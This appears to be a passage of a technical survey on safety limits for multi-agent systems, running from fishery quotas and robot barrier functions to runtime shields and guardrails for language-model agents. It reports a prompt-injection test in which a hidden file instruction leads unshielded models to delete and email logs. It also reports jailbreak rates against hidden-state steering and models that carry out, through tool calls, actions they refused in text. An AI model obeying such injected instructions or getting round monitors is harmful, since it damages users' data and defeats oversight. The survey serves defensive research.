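The simplest remedy is to divide the 45 fish into equal quotas of 9. If every agent takes the full quota, 35 fish remain and the next stock is exactly 70. The quota then has to fall to 7, because another round at 9 would bring the stock to 50. The equal quota for a current stock of $S$ is $(S-35)/5$, so every agent has to know the stock. Starting from a stock of 80, the largest quota that never needs revising is 8, the cap found in the first section.

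Equal quotas work badly when needs differ. Suppose four agents need 5 fish each and the fifth needs 15. They still need 35 in total, so quotas that match their needs are safe from a stock of 70. An equal quota would have to be at least 15 to meet the fifth agent's need, which would allow the group to take at least 75, and no stock is safe under that rule. But whoever sets unequal quotas has to know each agent's need, and agents that want more fish have a reason to overstate theirs.

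Even well-chosen quotas rule out most of the safe combinations. At a stock above 70, the agents may share $S - 70$ fish beyond their minimum catches in any way they like. Quotas fix each agent's share in advance. For $n$ agents, the combinations that quotas allow make up at most

$$\frac{n!}{n^n}$$

of all the safe ones, measured by volume. This is 50% for two agents, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. Many of the lost combinations are lopsided ones, in which one agent takes a lot and the rest take little. Agents whose needs vary from round to round would want to use these.

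### Other ways to share the limit

A central filter keeps all the safe combinations available, because it reduces the agents' proposals only if their total is too high. But the previous section's filter, which cut every proposed catch by the same amount, rewards exaggeration. It reduced five proposals of 14 to 11.5 each to meet a limit of 57.5. If one agent proposes 20 instead, it gets 16.3, and the others get 10.3. The filter can avoid this by applying one common ceiling, set so that the total meets the limit. In this example the ceiling is 11.5, whether the agent proposes 14 or 20.

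Taking turns also keeps every safe combination available, and needs only a running total. At a stock of 80, the first agent may take up to 17 as long as it leaves 7 for each of the others. Early agents have first choice, so the order should rotate. Later agents also have to trust the reported total.

Robots that must avoid each other often share responsibility for each pair's safety. Let $b$ be the slack in the pair's barrier condition before either robot acts, and let $a_i u_i$ and $a_j u_j$ be the effects of their actions. The joint condition and its equal split are

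$$a_i u_i + a_j u_j \ge -b \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i u_i \ge -\tfrac{b}{2}, \quad a_j u_j \ge -\tfrac{b}{2}.$$

Adding the last two inequalities gives the first, so the pair is safe if each robot satisfies its own inequality. An equal split can fail even when the robots could brake enough together. If the pair needs 6 units of braking and the robots can supply up to 5 and 2, the second can't supply its equal share of 3, although 4 from the first and 2 from the second would be enough. An unequal split solves this, but both robots must use the same split. They must also know which objects will cooperate. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) notes that an earlier learned method didn't distinguish other controlled agents from obstacles. Treating everything as an obstacle makes robots too cautious, but expecting obstacles to cooperate leads to collisions.

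Assume–guarantee contracts state what each agent promises and what it relies on. Suppose each of the five fishing agents promises to take at most 9 if the others take at most 9 in the same round. If all five take 17, none has broken the contract, because none of their conditions was met. An unconditional quota avoids this problem. A promise that depends only on earlier rounds also avoids it, because whoever exceeds the quota first breaks the promise.

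Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use contracts that hold with a stated probability. If each of five agents keeps its contract with 99% probability, all five do so with at least 95% probability, even if their failures are related. For a hundred agents, this lower bound falls to zero. The paper applies contracts to successive checks on a single agent, where each check's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption, and lists the extension to several agents as an open problem.

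| Arrangement | What agents exchange in each round | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Central filter | Proposals and replies | The filter, and that nobody can bypass it |
| Quotas | Nothing, if all can read the stock | That everybody keeps to their quota |
| Taking turns | A running total | That earlier agents report truthfully |
| Shared responsibility for pairs | Neighbours' positions and speeds | That each neighbour does its part |
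| Contracts | Whatever is needed to check the assumptions | That the assumptions hold |

### Learning an invariant set one agent at a time

Agents can also take turns while they learn. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, use this idea to find a controlled invariant set without searching all joint actions. Their method starts with a safety policy for each agent and repeats two steps:

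1. Compute the safety value of the current joint policy in every state.
2. Go through the agents in random order. Each picks the action that gives the highest safety value while the others' choices stay fixed, and later agents take earlier agents' changes into account.

If five agents each choose among ten possible catches, there are 100,000 joint actions in every state, but this method compares only 50. Li and Azizan prove that the method never lowers any state's value and that it converges to a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can improve the shared objective by changing only its own policy.

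Each agent also has a task policy, which earns rewards. Inside the set found so far, an agent may change its task policy only if the resulting joint action keeps the system in the set. Li and Azizan show that every agent always has such an action. The task policies converge to a *generalised Nash equilibrium*. Let $J$ be the shared objective and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of joint policies that meet the shared constraint. A joint policy $\pi^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$,

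$$J(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \le J(\pi^*) \quad\text{for every } \pi_i \text{ with } (\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $\pi^*_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. In other words, no agent can do better on its own without breaking the shared constraint. This doesn't determine how the agents share the limit. If the objective is the total catch in a single round at a stock of 80, five catches of 9 form such an equilibrium, and so do one catch of 17 and four of 7.

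#### Why the set can be too small

An equilibrium can miss part of the joint kernel because some improvements require several agents to change at once. Suppose each of the five fishing agents may take 7 to 14 fish, and all begin with a policy of taking 14. From a stock of 80 they leave 10 fish, and the stock then doubles to 20. If one agent alone cuts its catch to 7, the next stock is 34, still less than the 35 fish that five agents need at minimum. In either case, the other agents' policies empty the lake one round later.

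With the margin $S - 35$ and a discount factor close to 1, the safety value is therefore the same whether or not one agent cuts back. Li and Azizan suggest breaking ties by keeping the current action, so every agent keeps taking 14 and the method never adds 80 to the safe set. But 80 is well inside the kernel, and the agents would have been safe if all five had cut back together. If they had started with a policy of taking 7, the method would have found the whole kernel.

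Li and Azizan acknowledge that the final set depends on the starting policy and the order of updates. They call it a "maximal identifiable" set and treat every state outside it as unsafe, because the method can't tell whether such a state is truly unsafe or a safe one it missed. When the calculations are exact, the resulting error is to treat some safe states as unsafe. A designer can reduce this error by starting from the most restrained policy known, or by letting small groups of agents change together, which takes more computation.

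#### What the experiments tested

The proofs cover systems with finitely many states and actions. For larger systems, Li and Azizan use neural networks, and the strict guarantees no longer apply. They tested this version on three simulated robots, each with its joints divided among two to four agents. One robot had to run forward while keeping its torso nearly level and staying under a speed limit.

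Two standard learning methods with no safety constraint broke the limits heavily in all six set-ups. Li and Azizan's method earned much higher rewards than two existing safe-learning methods, with similar or fewer violations. On one robot, it broke the limits more often early in training than one of those methods, because it quickly learned to run fast and only later learned to respect the speed limit. The agents in these tests controlled parts of one body and trained together, so the results don't show how the method would work for separately owned agents drawing on a shared resource.

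### Barrier functions for robot teams

The largest distributed systems have come from work on collision avoidance. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) starts from the fact that a team is safe exactly when every agent's neighbourhood is safe. Each agent can therefore check its own surroundings, and none needs to know the state of the whole team.

GCBF+ builds a single barrier function $h$ for teams of any size, which each agent applies to its own position and those of nearby agents and obstacles. A neighbour's influence must fade smoothly to zero at the edge of the sensing range so that $h$ doesn't jump when a neighbour enters or leaves. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a valid $h$ exists and all the agents' actions meet its barrier condition, a team of any size that starts in the safe set never has a collision.

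The theorem doesn't cover the neural network that GCBF+ trains as $h$, because Zhang and colleagues don't verify that the network meets the barrier condition everywhere. A second network computes each agent's action from local observations. The agents don't exchange their planned actions, so the method relies on every agent using the same trained policy.

After training with 8 agents, GCBF+ kept more than 80% of agents free of collisions in tests with over 1,000, so up to about 200 could have collided at least once. Crowding seems to matter more than the number of agents. The hardest tests put 1,024 agents into the same space that had held 8. In a flat area with one-sixteenth of that density, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision, even with 128 obstacles.

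Zhang and colleagues couldn't run a central filter with more than 32 agents because the computation took too long, but they ran the equal split of pairwise constraints with up to 256. With a strict limit on how fast $h$ could fall, the equal split was about as safe as GCBF+, but many agents never reached their goals. With a looser limit, agents needed more force than their motors could supply, and collisions became more common.

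In 32 trials with six real drones swapping places, GCBF+ had no collisions. With 95% confidence, its collision rate is below about 9% per trial.

In *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the other robots share a policy. Their method, HaMMAR, learns a safety value function for one robot facing another that makes the worst possible moves. Each robot then plans a path that keeps this value above a threshold with respect to every other robot. They demonstrated the method on two real robot arms that had to hold cups upright while moving past each other.

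The method needs perfect knowledge of where the other robots are and how they can move. Its value function comes from a neural network trained the same way as DeepReach, so it has no proof of safety. Even an exact pairwise value function wouldn't guarantee safety for three robots, as Bansal and Tomlin's three-vehicle example showed.

### Why a shared stock is harder to divide

In collision avoidance, each constraint involves two agents, and only a limited number of other agents can fit within an agent's sensing range without touching. Each agent's work therefore stays roughly constant as the team grows, as long as the density doesn't rise. An agent's mistake also has no immediate effect on agents far away.

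A shared stock links every agent to every other. In a group of five, if one agent takes 10 fish too many, the loss affects the other four in the next round. A single barrier function for groups of any size can't work in the fishery, because each extra agent raises the smallest safe stock by 14. The problem remains even if the lake is larger and can hold 20 fish per agent. When that lake is full, the safe total catch for a group of $n$ agents is $13n$, and an agent that assumes the others will take 7 each would conclude that it can safely take $6n + 7$, which is 37 fish in a group of five and 607 in a group of a hundred.

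The arithmetic is easier than in collision avoidance because the agents affect the stock only through their total catch. A filter adds up $n$ catches and compares the total with one limit. The difficulty is in finding out every agent's catch and making every agent accept the result.

*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses constraints that depend on several agents' states. Each agent estimates the states it can't observe and uses a modified constraint that allows for errors in those estimates. Meeting the modified constraint also meets the original. An agent could estimate a fish stock in the same way, but would need a wider margin the less it knew about recent catches.

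### Deadlock

A team can stay within every limit and still get stuck. In the tests of GCBF+, fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents were blocking one another. With a rival method that rewarded agents for reaching their goals, nearly all of them did, but there were more collisions. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ as its controller, leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because of such deadlocks.

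The same thing can happen on a computing cluster. Suppose the cluster has 100 processors and two agents each need 60 to finish a job. They collect processors gradually and release none until they are done. If each holds 45, only 10 are free but both need 15 more, so neither can ever finish, even though they have broken no limit. To avoid this, at least one agent must hold 40 or fewer, so that the other can reach 60, finish and release its processors. The banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s, applies this principle by granting a request only if all the jobs could still finish in some order afterwards.

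A barrier function for collisions can't detect deadlock, because deadlocked robots stand still and don't collide. The designer can add each agent's waiting time to the state and limit it. Deadlock then violates that limit, and the viability kernel excludes states from which deadlock is unavoidable.

### Agents that join, leave or lose contact

Adding an agent can make a safe state unsafe. Five fishing agents are safe with 80 fish in the lake, but six need at least 84. If the newcomer waits one round while the others take a total of 35, the stock rises to 90 and all six can fish safely. The lake can support at most seven agents.

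Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, give a procedure for deciding when robots may join or leave. Each agent has a function $h_\ell$ that is zero when it is safe and otherwise measures how badly it breaks its limits. From one step to the next, this measure may change by at most

$$-\Delta h_\ell + \beta_\ell, \qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_\ell \beta_\ell \le 0,$$

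where $\Delta h_\ell$ is positive whenever the agent is unsafe. A positive $\beta_\ell$ lets one agent become temporarily less safe, but others have to make up for it, so the total violation falls. A car in a line might, for example, move too close to the one ahead to make room for another approaching fast from behind.

When an agent asks to join or leave, the system predicts what would happen over a fixed number of steps. It accepts the request only if the total violation at the end is small enough for the group to recover and no agent breaks its limits on the way by more than it has agreed to tolerate. Checking the total requires a sum over the whole network. The agents can avoid this sum if each keeps its own final violation within an equal share of the permitted total, which is more cautious for the same reason that equal quotas are.

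In a simulation of 40 vehicles, every vehicle tried to accelerate at twice the permitted maximum, and two began in contact with the one ahead. The filter brought them all back to safe distances. Ohnemus and colleagues estimate that computing time would stay roughly constant as the group grew, if each vehicle did its own share of the computation and communication took no time. They also tested four miniature cars, which recovered after joining at high speed. A central computer did the calculations for that test and admitted every car without running the two checks, so the test did not show whether the checks make good decisions.

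Agents may also sometimes need to disconnect to save energy or reduce the risk of attack. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which each agent calculates an upper bound on the error in its estimate of the system's state, and reconnects before the bound reaches a safety threshold. They prove that this keeps linear systems with bounded noise safe, and test it on a simulation of four connected power grids.

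In the fishery, an agent couldn't stay disconnected for long. If each of the other four takes between 7 and 8 fish per round, an agent that knows today's stock exactly will be able to place it only within a range of 8 fish after one round, 24 after two and 56 after three, unless the lake fills up. The range grows quickly because the remaining fish double every round.

### What no algorithm can decide

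When agents can't share all their information, there may be no way to find out whether a safe arrangement exists. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether two components that receive different inputs and can't communicate have strategies that jointly satisfy it.

A safety requirement alone can make it undecidable whether agents can stay safe forever. Suppose the rules require each of two agents, when asked, to recite the successive steps of a computer program's run. Neither agent knows when the other was asked, and the rules require their answers to be consistent. To be certain of passing, both have to recite the true run. If the rules also forbid them to recite a final step, the agents can stay safe forever exactly when the program never stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

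The result doesn't apply if the agents share everything they observe, because they can then act as a single controller. It also doesn't apply over a fixed number of rounds, but Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that even then, with only two agents, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. A designer can still prove that a particular arrangement is safe. The fishery's quotas, for example, are easy to check and need no communication beyond the stock reading.

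Franco and Gershenson prove a different kind of limit, which applies even to a single agent. No algorithm can determine, for every agent that can write and run programs, whether it will ever run one that behaves the same way as a known dangerous program. An agent could, for example, run a harmless program first and the dangerous one only if the first finishes, so predicting its behaviour would require solving the halting problem. If the agent's memory and running time are bounded, predicting whether it will run a dangerous program becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete.

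This is a problem for contracts in which an agent promises never to run a certain kind of program, since nobody can check every such promise in advance. Quotas on a shared resource avoid the problem because a cluster's scheduler can count the processors an agent is using and stop allocating more, without predicting what the agent's programs will do.

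## Certifying language-model agents from data

Most of a language-model agent's actions are harder to measure than its processor use. The agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to read a file, send an email or move money, and some of them can't be undone. To compute a safe region, a designer needs a state and a rule for how it changes, but nobody has equations of motion for a language model. The agent's next action can depend on the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies, which keeps growing. The agent's owner may also replace the model within months, which would make any analysis of the old one obsolete.

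Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, certify a list of permitted calls without analyzing the language model. They use logs to estimate how the surrounding software responds to each call.

### From transcripts to a finite state

The designer first chooses *predicates*, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the agent can write files or whether it has made an irreversible call. The state $s$ is the list of current answers. Ten predicates give at most 1,024 states, however long the transcript gets. An action $a$ is a type of tool call. If a detail of the call matters for safety, such as which directory a deletion applies to, the action or the state must include it. One action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person.

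A *shield* $D$ lists the calls that the agent may execute in each state, always including HALT. Baheri and Wei want to bound the probability that an agent behind the shield reaches an unsafe state within $T$ calls. If the designer knew the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state, this would be a short calculation. Set $V_0$ to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and work backwards:

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

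The value stays at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 after a halt. In each state, this recursion chooses the most dangerous action on the list, whereas the one for the stochastic viability kernel chose the safest, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's good intentions. This gives a probabilistic version of the invariance kernel, in which the shield limits the available actions as the cap on catches did in the fishery.

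### What the logs contribute

Since the designer doesn't know $P$, the method surrounds each estimate with a confidence set. For each state-action pair, the designer lists the possible next states and decides in advance to use exactly the first $n$ records. Choosing $n$ after looking at the logs could bias the estimate, because how often an agent reaches a state depends on what happened earlier. If the logs contain fewer than $n$ records for a pair, the method allows any probabilities over the listed next states.

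Otherwise, it allows all probabilities whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $k \ge 2$ is the number of listed outcomes, $R$ is the number of state–action pairs, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. The recursion then runs with the worst probabilities in each set. In practice, this means moving up to $\beta/2$ of the probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous.

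Suppose there are 100 pairs with two possible outcomes each, 4,000 records per pair, and $\delta$ is 5%. Then $\beta$ is about 0.064. If one outcome is harmful and never occurred in those 4,000 records, the calculation still gives it a probability of 3.2% per call, or about 28% over ten calls. Halving the 3.2% takes four times as many records. With logs of this size, getting a bound close to zero depends mainly on the lists of possible outcomes, which the designer writes by hand. The guarantee holds only if these lists include every outcome that can happen. Extra outcomes loosen the bound but don't invalidate it.

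### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- Once the state and the call are known, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of the next state. This is the *Markov assumption*.
- The system never leaves an unsafe state, because the harm is permanent.
- HALT leads to a safe end from every state that isn't already unsafe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whoever makes it.
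- The lists of possible outcomes are complete.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, the computed bound then holds for every controller that obeys the shield, including one that remembers the whole transcript or acts at random. An owner can replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, permissions, environment and definition of harm stay the same. The designer can use the same logs to choose the shield.

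#### The all-halt shield

To find a shield, Baheri and Wei start by permitting everything, then forbid one call in one state at a time. They prefer to forbid calls whose removal most reduces risk and that a competent agent needs least. In the worst case, the search ends with a shield that permits only HALT, which they call "safe and useless". The search always succeeds because this shield has a certified risk of zero for any logs and any risk budget.

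Like the STOP theorem in the Agent Viability Framework, this result shows that a certified option always exists, but not that the agent can do any work. A designer should therefore report how many tasks the agent completes alongside the risk. The result also depends on halting being safe. In the fishery without savings, where halting starves the agents, the all-halt shield would pass only if the predicates left out hunger. If HALT counted as safe only in the capture basin of acceptable stopping points, the search could fail, and the designer would learn that it had found no safe arrangement.

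### What happened in the experiments

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid whose true probabilities they knew. An agent had to get around an unsafe block, and 16% of its moves slipped. From 12,000 logged runs, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. But the shield forbade about half of the state–action pairs. It would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used every record.

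The second environment was a simulated file system, in which the agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a production file. The logs came from a careful scripted agent that never came near the two harmful sequences of calls. A simpler method that relied on the observed frequencies certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's method made worst-case assumptions about calls missing from the logs and blocked both sequences, while forbidding only 4.2% of the pairs.

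They then put language models behind this shield without adjusting the shield. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows five of the seven controllers. Temperature sets how random a model's choices are.

| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Tasks completed without shield | Tasks completed with shield |
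|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused an unsafe outcome in the 1,050 shielded episodes. With 95% confidence, each controller's rate of unsafe outcomes is below 2%, and their average rate is below 0.29%. The 3B model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. It did better with the shield because it went back and asked when the shield blocked that call. The 1.5B model began every episode with a forbidden call and ended in a halt, so it was safe but never finished a task.

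These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The theorem also covers stronger models if they can act only through the listed calls. A stronger model might be better at finding effects that the predicates and outcome lists leave out, and the experiments provide little evidence about this.

### When the state leaves something out

No short list of predicates is likely to satisfy the Markov assumption exactly. Suppose that two transcripts with the same state can give next-state probabilities that differ by at most $\eta$ in total. Then at most $\eta/2$ of the probability can shift towards harm in each step, and Baheri and Wei prove that the risk bound rises by at most $T\eta/2$. For 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, this is

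$$\frac{20 \times 0.01}{2} = 0.1.$$

A certificate of 5% becomes 15%. Over 1,000 steps, keeping the addition to one percentage point would require a tolerance of 0.00002.

Logs can't establish a tolerance that small without a great deal of data. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on the previous one as well as the current one. They found no sign of this with the full set of predicates, but did detect it when they removed the confirmation predicate. But in the file system, the largest difference they measured was 0.08, which could easily be chance. If the true difference were that large, it would add 0.4 to the bound over ten steps. The test also misses any dependence on older events. They conclude that the test can refute a set of predicates but never certify one.

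Yes-or-no predicates are also clumsy for recording running totals, which matter for any shared budget. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the gate a counter for each recipient and day, so it can enforce a daily cap on transfers. Ray also proves that a gate that acts before each call can't enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can't undo a payment, and blocking one might spoil a sequence that would have satisfied the rule.

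The method also needs a way to determine whether each predicate is true. In the file system these were plain facts, but deciding whether "this email contains personal data" is true takes judgement. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield that uses a language model to turn task descriptions and tool outputs into predicates. Any labelling mistakes by the model would add error that Baheri and Wei's bound doesn't include.

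#### Learning the state instead

Other researchers learn the state from data, but they often judge it by a standard other than safety. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) accepts a summary if the agent performs its task as well with the summary as with the full history. Such a summary could omit an earlier irreversible call that no longer matters for the task. *ReGA* (2025) groups a model's internal activations into clusters and scores each cluster by its share of safe inputs, so a high-scoring cluster can still contain unsafe inputs.

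Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure how much such merging increases a controller's loss. In an illustrative example, two selected internal features have the same values for a request to arrange a meeting and a request to fabricate documents. A controller that receives only those features must treat both requests alike. Its best response, refusing both, has an average loss of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for a controller that can tell the requests apart. More training can't close this gap because the controller doesn't receive the missing information.

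### Learning to predict failure

Blocking a call isn't always safe. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer leads to a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a *predictive guardrail* that also finds an action that avoids the harm.

They start from the definition of the viability kernel, but replace the true state with a learned representation $z$ of the agent's recent observations and actions. The *latent safe set* contains every $z$ from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Failure means an outcome in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. To find the set, they train a function $Q(z,a)$ towards

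$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Bigr\},$$

where $\ell$ is the margin to failure, $s'$ and $z'$ are the next state and its representation, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A simulator supplies the outcomes. If $Q$ is positive for the agent's proposed action, the guardrail passes it. Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes its *recovery policy*, which picks the action with the highest $Q$.

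The discount $\gamma$ makes training stable, but it can cause the rule to rate a situation as safe when a distant failure is unavoidable. Suppose an account will stay $10 above its limit for ten steps, and an unavoidable bill will then take it permanently $1 below. Even with perfect training, the rule gives the current situation a value of about +0.05, which counts as safe. (This calculation is not in the paper.) El-Hajj and colleagues designed the discounted equation mentioned earlier to avoid such errors.

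In a driving simulation that described the scene in text, the guardrail acting alone reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the true state reached it in 85.2%. GPT-5 with minimal thinking did best among the general-purpose models that Pandya and colleagues tried without training, at 39.5%. But the guardrail overestimated its own recovery policy, flagging only 56% of the proposed actions from which that policy would have failed.

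In a simulated shop, an agent could remove a few items before checkout to bring a cart below $50. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and the small model from which Pandya and colleagues built the guardrail succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to rank the methods.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that checked only one step ahead and stopped the agent when it detected danger. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, but the agents did not reach their goals more often. Adding a recovery policy didn't help much, since the warnings came too late for the agent to recover.

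*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures by using predicates to build a model of the agent's behaviour. In household tasks, halting the agent at the strictest setting cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but task completion fell from 59.4% to 10.4%. Warning the agent and letting it reconsider gave 14.1% unsafe outcomes and 47.7% completion. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task, but their formula requires at least 530 for a guarantee. The predictions describe one agent, so they become unreliable if that agent is replaced. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by allowing for every controller.

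#### Prediction and proof

Pandya and colleagues state that their guardrail has no formal guarantee. They measured its failure rate in the situations they tested, and a new agent could steer into situations where the guardrail is wrong. Baheri and Wei's bound covers untested agents, but only for harms the designer has written down, and their shield can't suggest a recovery.

The two methods could be combined, with a learned recovery policy proposing actions and the shield blocking any that aren't on its allowed list. The theorem covers this case because the agent and its guardrail together are another controller. Neither paper tests the combination.

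### Barriers on hidden states

A language model computes lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, as it produces each word. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses, then uses the classifiers as control barrier functions. When a hidden state $h$ violates a learned barrier $b$, the BarrierSteer method changes the state's movement $u$ as little as needed to satisfy $\nabla b(h) \cdot u + \alpha\, b(h) \ge 0$.

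On Ministral-8B, this cut the success rate of standard attacks from 51% to under 1%, and of attacks adapted to the defence from 74% to 20%. On Gemma-2-9B, adapted attacks still succeeded 53% of the time. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property, and that it applies to the hidden states and not to the worst-case text.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The strength of an internal refusal signal helped predict these calls, but restoring the signal prevented only some of them, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. In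 *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found models that refused in text while their tool calls carried out the forbidden action.

Better classifiers wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the same hidden state can correspond to different states of the world. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system with two variables, only one of which is kept in the representation. The omitted variable grows without limit and makes the system less and less safe, but never affects the one that is kept. The barrier on the representation therefore always indicates safety, and no monitor that uses only the representation and the actions can detect the failure. If differences in the omitted variable shrink over time instead, a barrier on the representation can still apply to the real system with a finite safety margin.

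In the fishery, differences that don't show up in the agents' hidden states grow instead. If five agents take 35 fish a round and their hidden states reflect only their catches, those states are identical for six rounds whether the stock starts at 69 or 70. Staying in a region of hidden states is therefore evidence about the world only if those states carry the information that safety depends on. For a shared resource, they must at least reliably reflect how much is left.

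### What fails with several agents

Suppose one of the five fishing agents has a shield built from its own logs. There are 80 fish in the lake, and the agent takes 9. If the other four also take 9 each, the next stock is 70, which is safe, but if they have agreed in private messages to take 14 each, the next stock is 30. The shielded agent's state and action are the same in both cases, so the next stock also depends on the others' hidden plans, which violates the Markov assumption. When those plans fully determine the outcome, $\eta$ takes its maximum value of 2, and the correction $T\eta/2$ reaches 1 after a single step, which makes the bound useless.

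The method assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model takes it. This assumption fails when the other agents adapt to their partner. For example, they might take 9 while they trust it, and 14 after its owner replaces it with an unfamiliar model. The owner then needs a new certificate to swap models, and avoiding that was the method's main attraction. The shield can cause the same problem. Ray proves that when blocking changes what agents propose later, logs collected without a gate may not be enough to determine how the system behaves with one. Baheri and Wei's worst case covers such changes in the shielded agent, but not in its neighbours.

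#### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to put all the agents behind one shield. The theorem holds for any controller, so a group of agents whose calls pass through the shield one at a time counts as a single controller. The worst case then covers the agents' hidden plans and mutual adaptation, because both take place inside that controller. The state must include the shared resource, and nothing outside the shield may draw on it. The horizon must also count every agent's calls. If five agents make 20 calls each, a tolerance of 0.01 can add 0.5 to the bound instead of 0.1.

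When some agents belong to other people, the designer can list everything those agents could do within enforced limits and allow any probability distribution over the results. Baheri and Wei's proof still holds, because it only requires the true distribution to be in the allowed set, whatever that distribution depends on. The result is again the guaranteed kernel, which may be empty if the limits are loose.

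A less cautious approach bounds how much the other agents adapt. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) assumes a limit on how far other agents' paths can shift when a robot changes its policy, and widens the robot's safety margin by that amount before each change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates the margin repeatedly as the others respond. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to agents that share the calculation.

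Agents could also register their next calls before making them, so that plans become part of the state. This helps only if the service rejects unregistered calls.

| Repair | What it still needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One shield for the whole group | Control of every route to the resource | Follows from the theorem; untested with several agents |
| Worst case over outside agents | Enforced limits on what they can do | Follows from the same proof; untested with language models |
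| A bound on adaptation | A known limit on how strongly others respond | Binny ran simulations with two and three agents; untested with language models |
| Registered plans | A service that enforces them | Untested |

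## Comparing the region with how agents behave

Researchers have let groups of language-model agents manage shared resources in simulations, without any shield, and the groups often ran the resource down. A collapse doesn't by itself show that the agents chose badly, because some of the tasks are impossible. The kernel can tell the two apart. If the starting state lies outside it, no behaviour would have met the limits. If it lies inside, a safe policy existed and the agents didn't follow it. (The kernels below follow from each experiment's published rules and are not in the papers.)

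### Three fisheries, one of them impossible

Rehm ran the five-agent fishery with eight models, two from each of four families: Mistral (Large 3 and Small 4), Claude (Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), Qwen 3.5 (122B and Flash) and GPT-5.4 (Nano and Mini). In each run, one model played all five agents for up to twelve rounds. Every run began with a full lake of 100 fish and empty accounts. The lake's capacity then stayed at 100 or fell to 65 or 56. The agents could always talk, but only some groups could write laws and vote on them. The last two columns of the table each give the share, out of 40 runs, that lasted twelve rounds with no agent starving.

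| Final capacity | Stocks that can feed five forever | Stocks that can feed fewer forever | Twelve rounds with all five | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 to 100 | four: 56 to 100 | possible | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | none | four: 56 to 65 | possible with savings | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | none | four: only 56; three: 42 to 56 | impossible without outside help | 0.0% | 2.5% |

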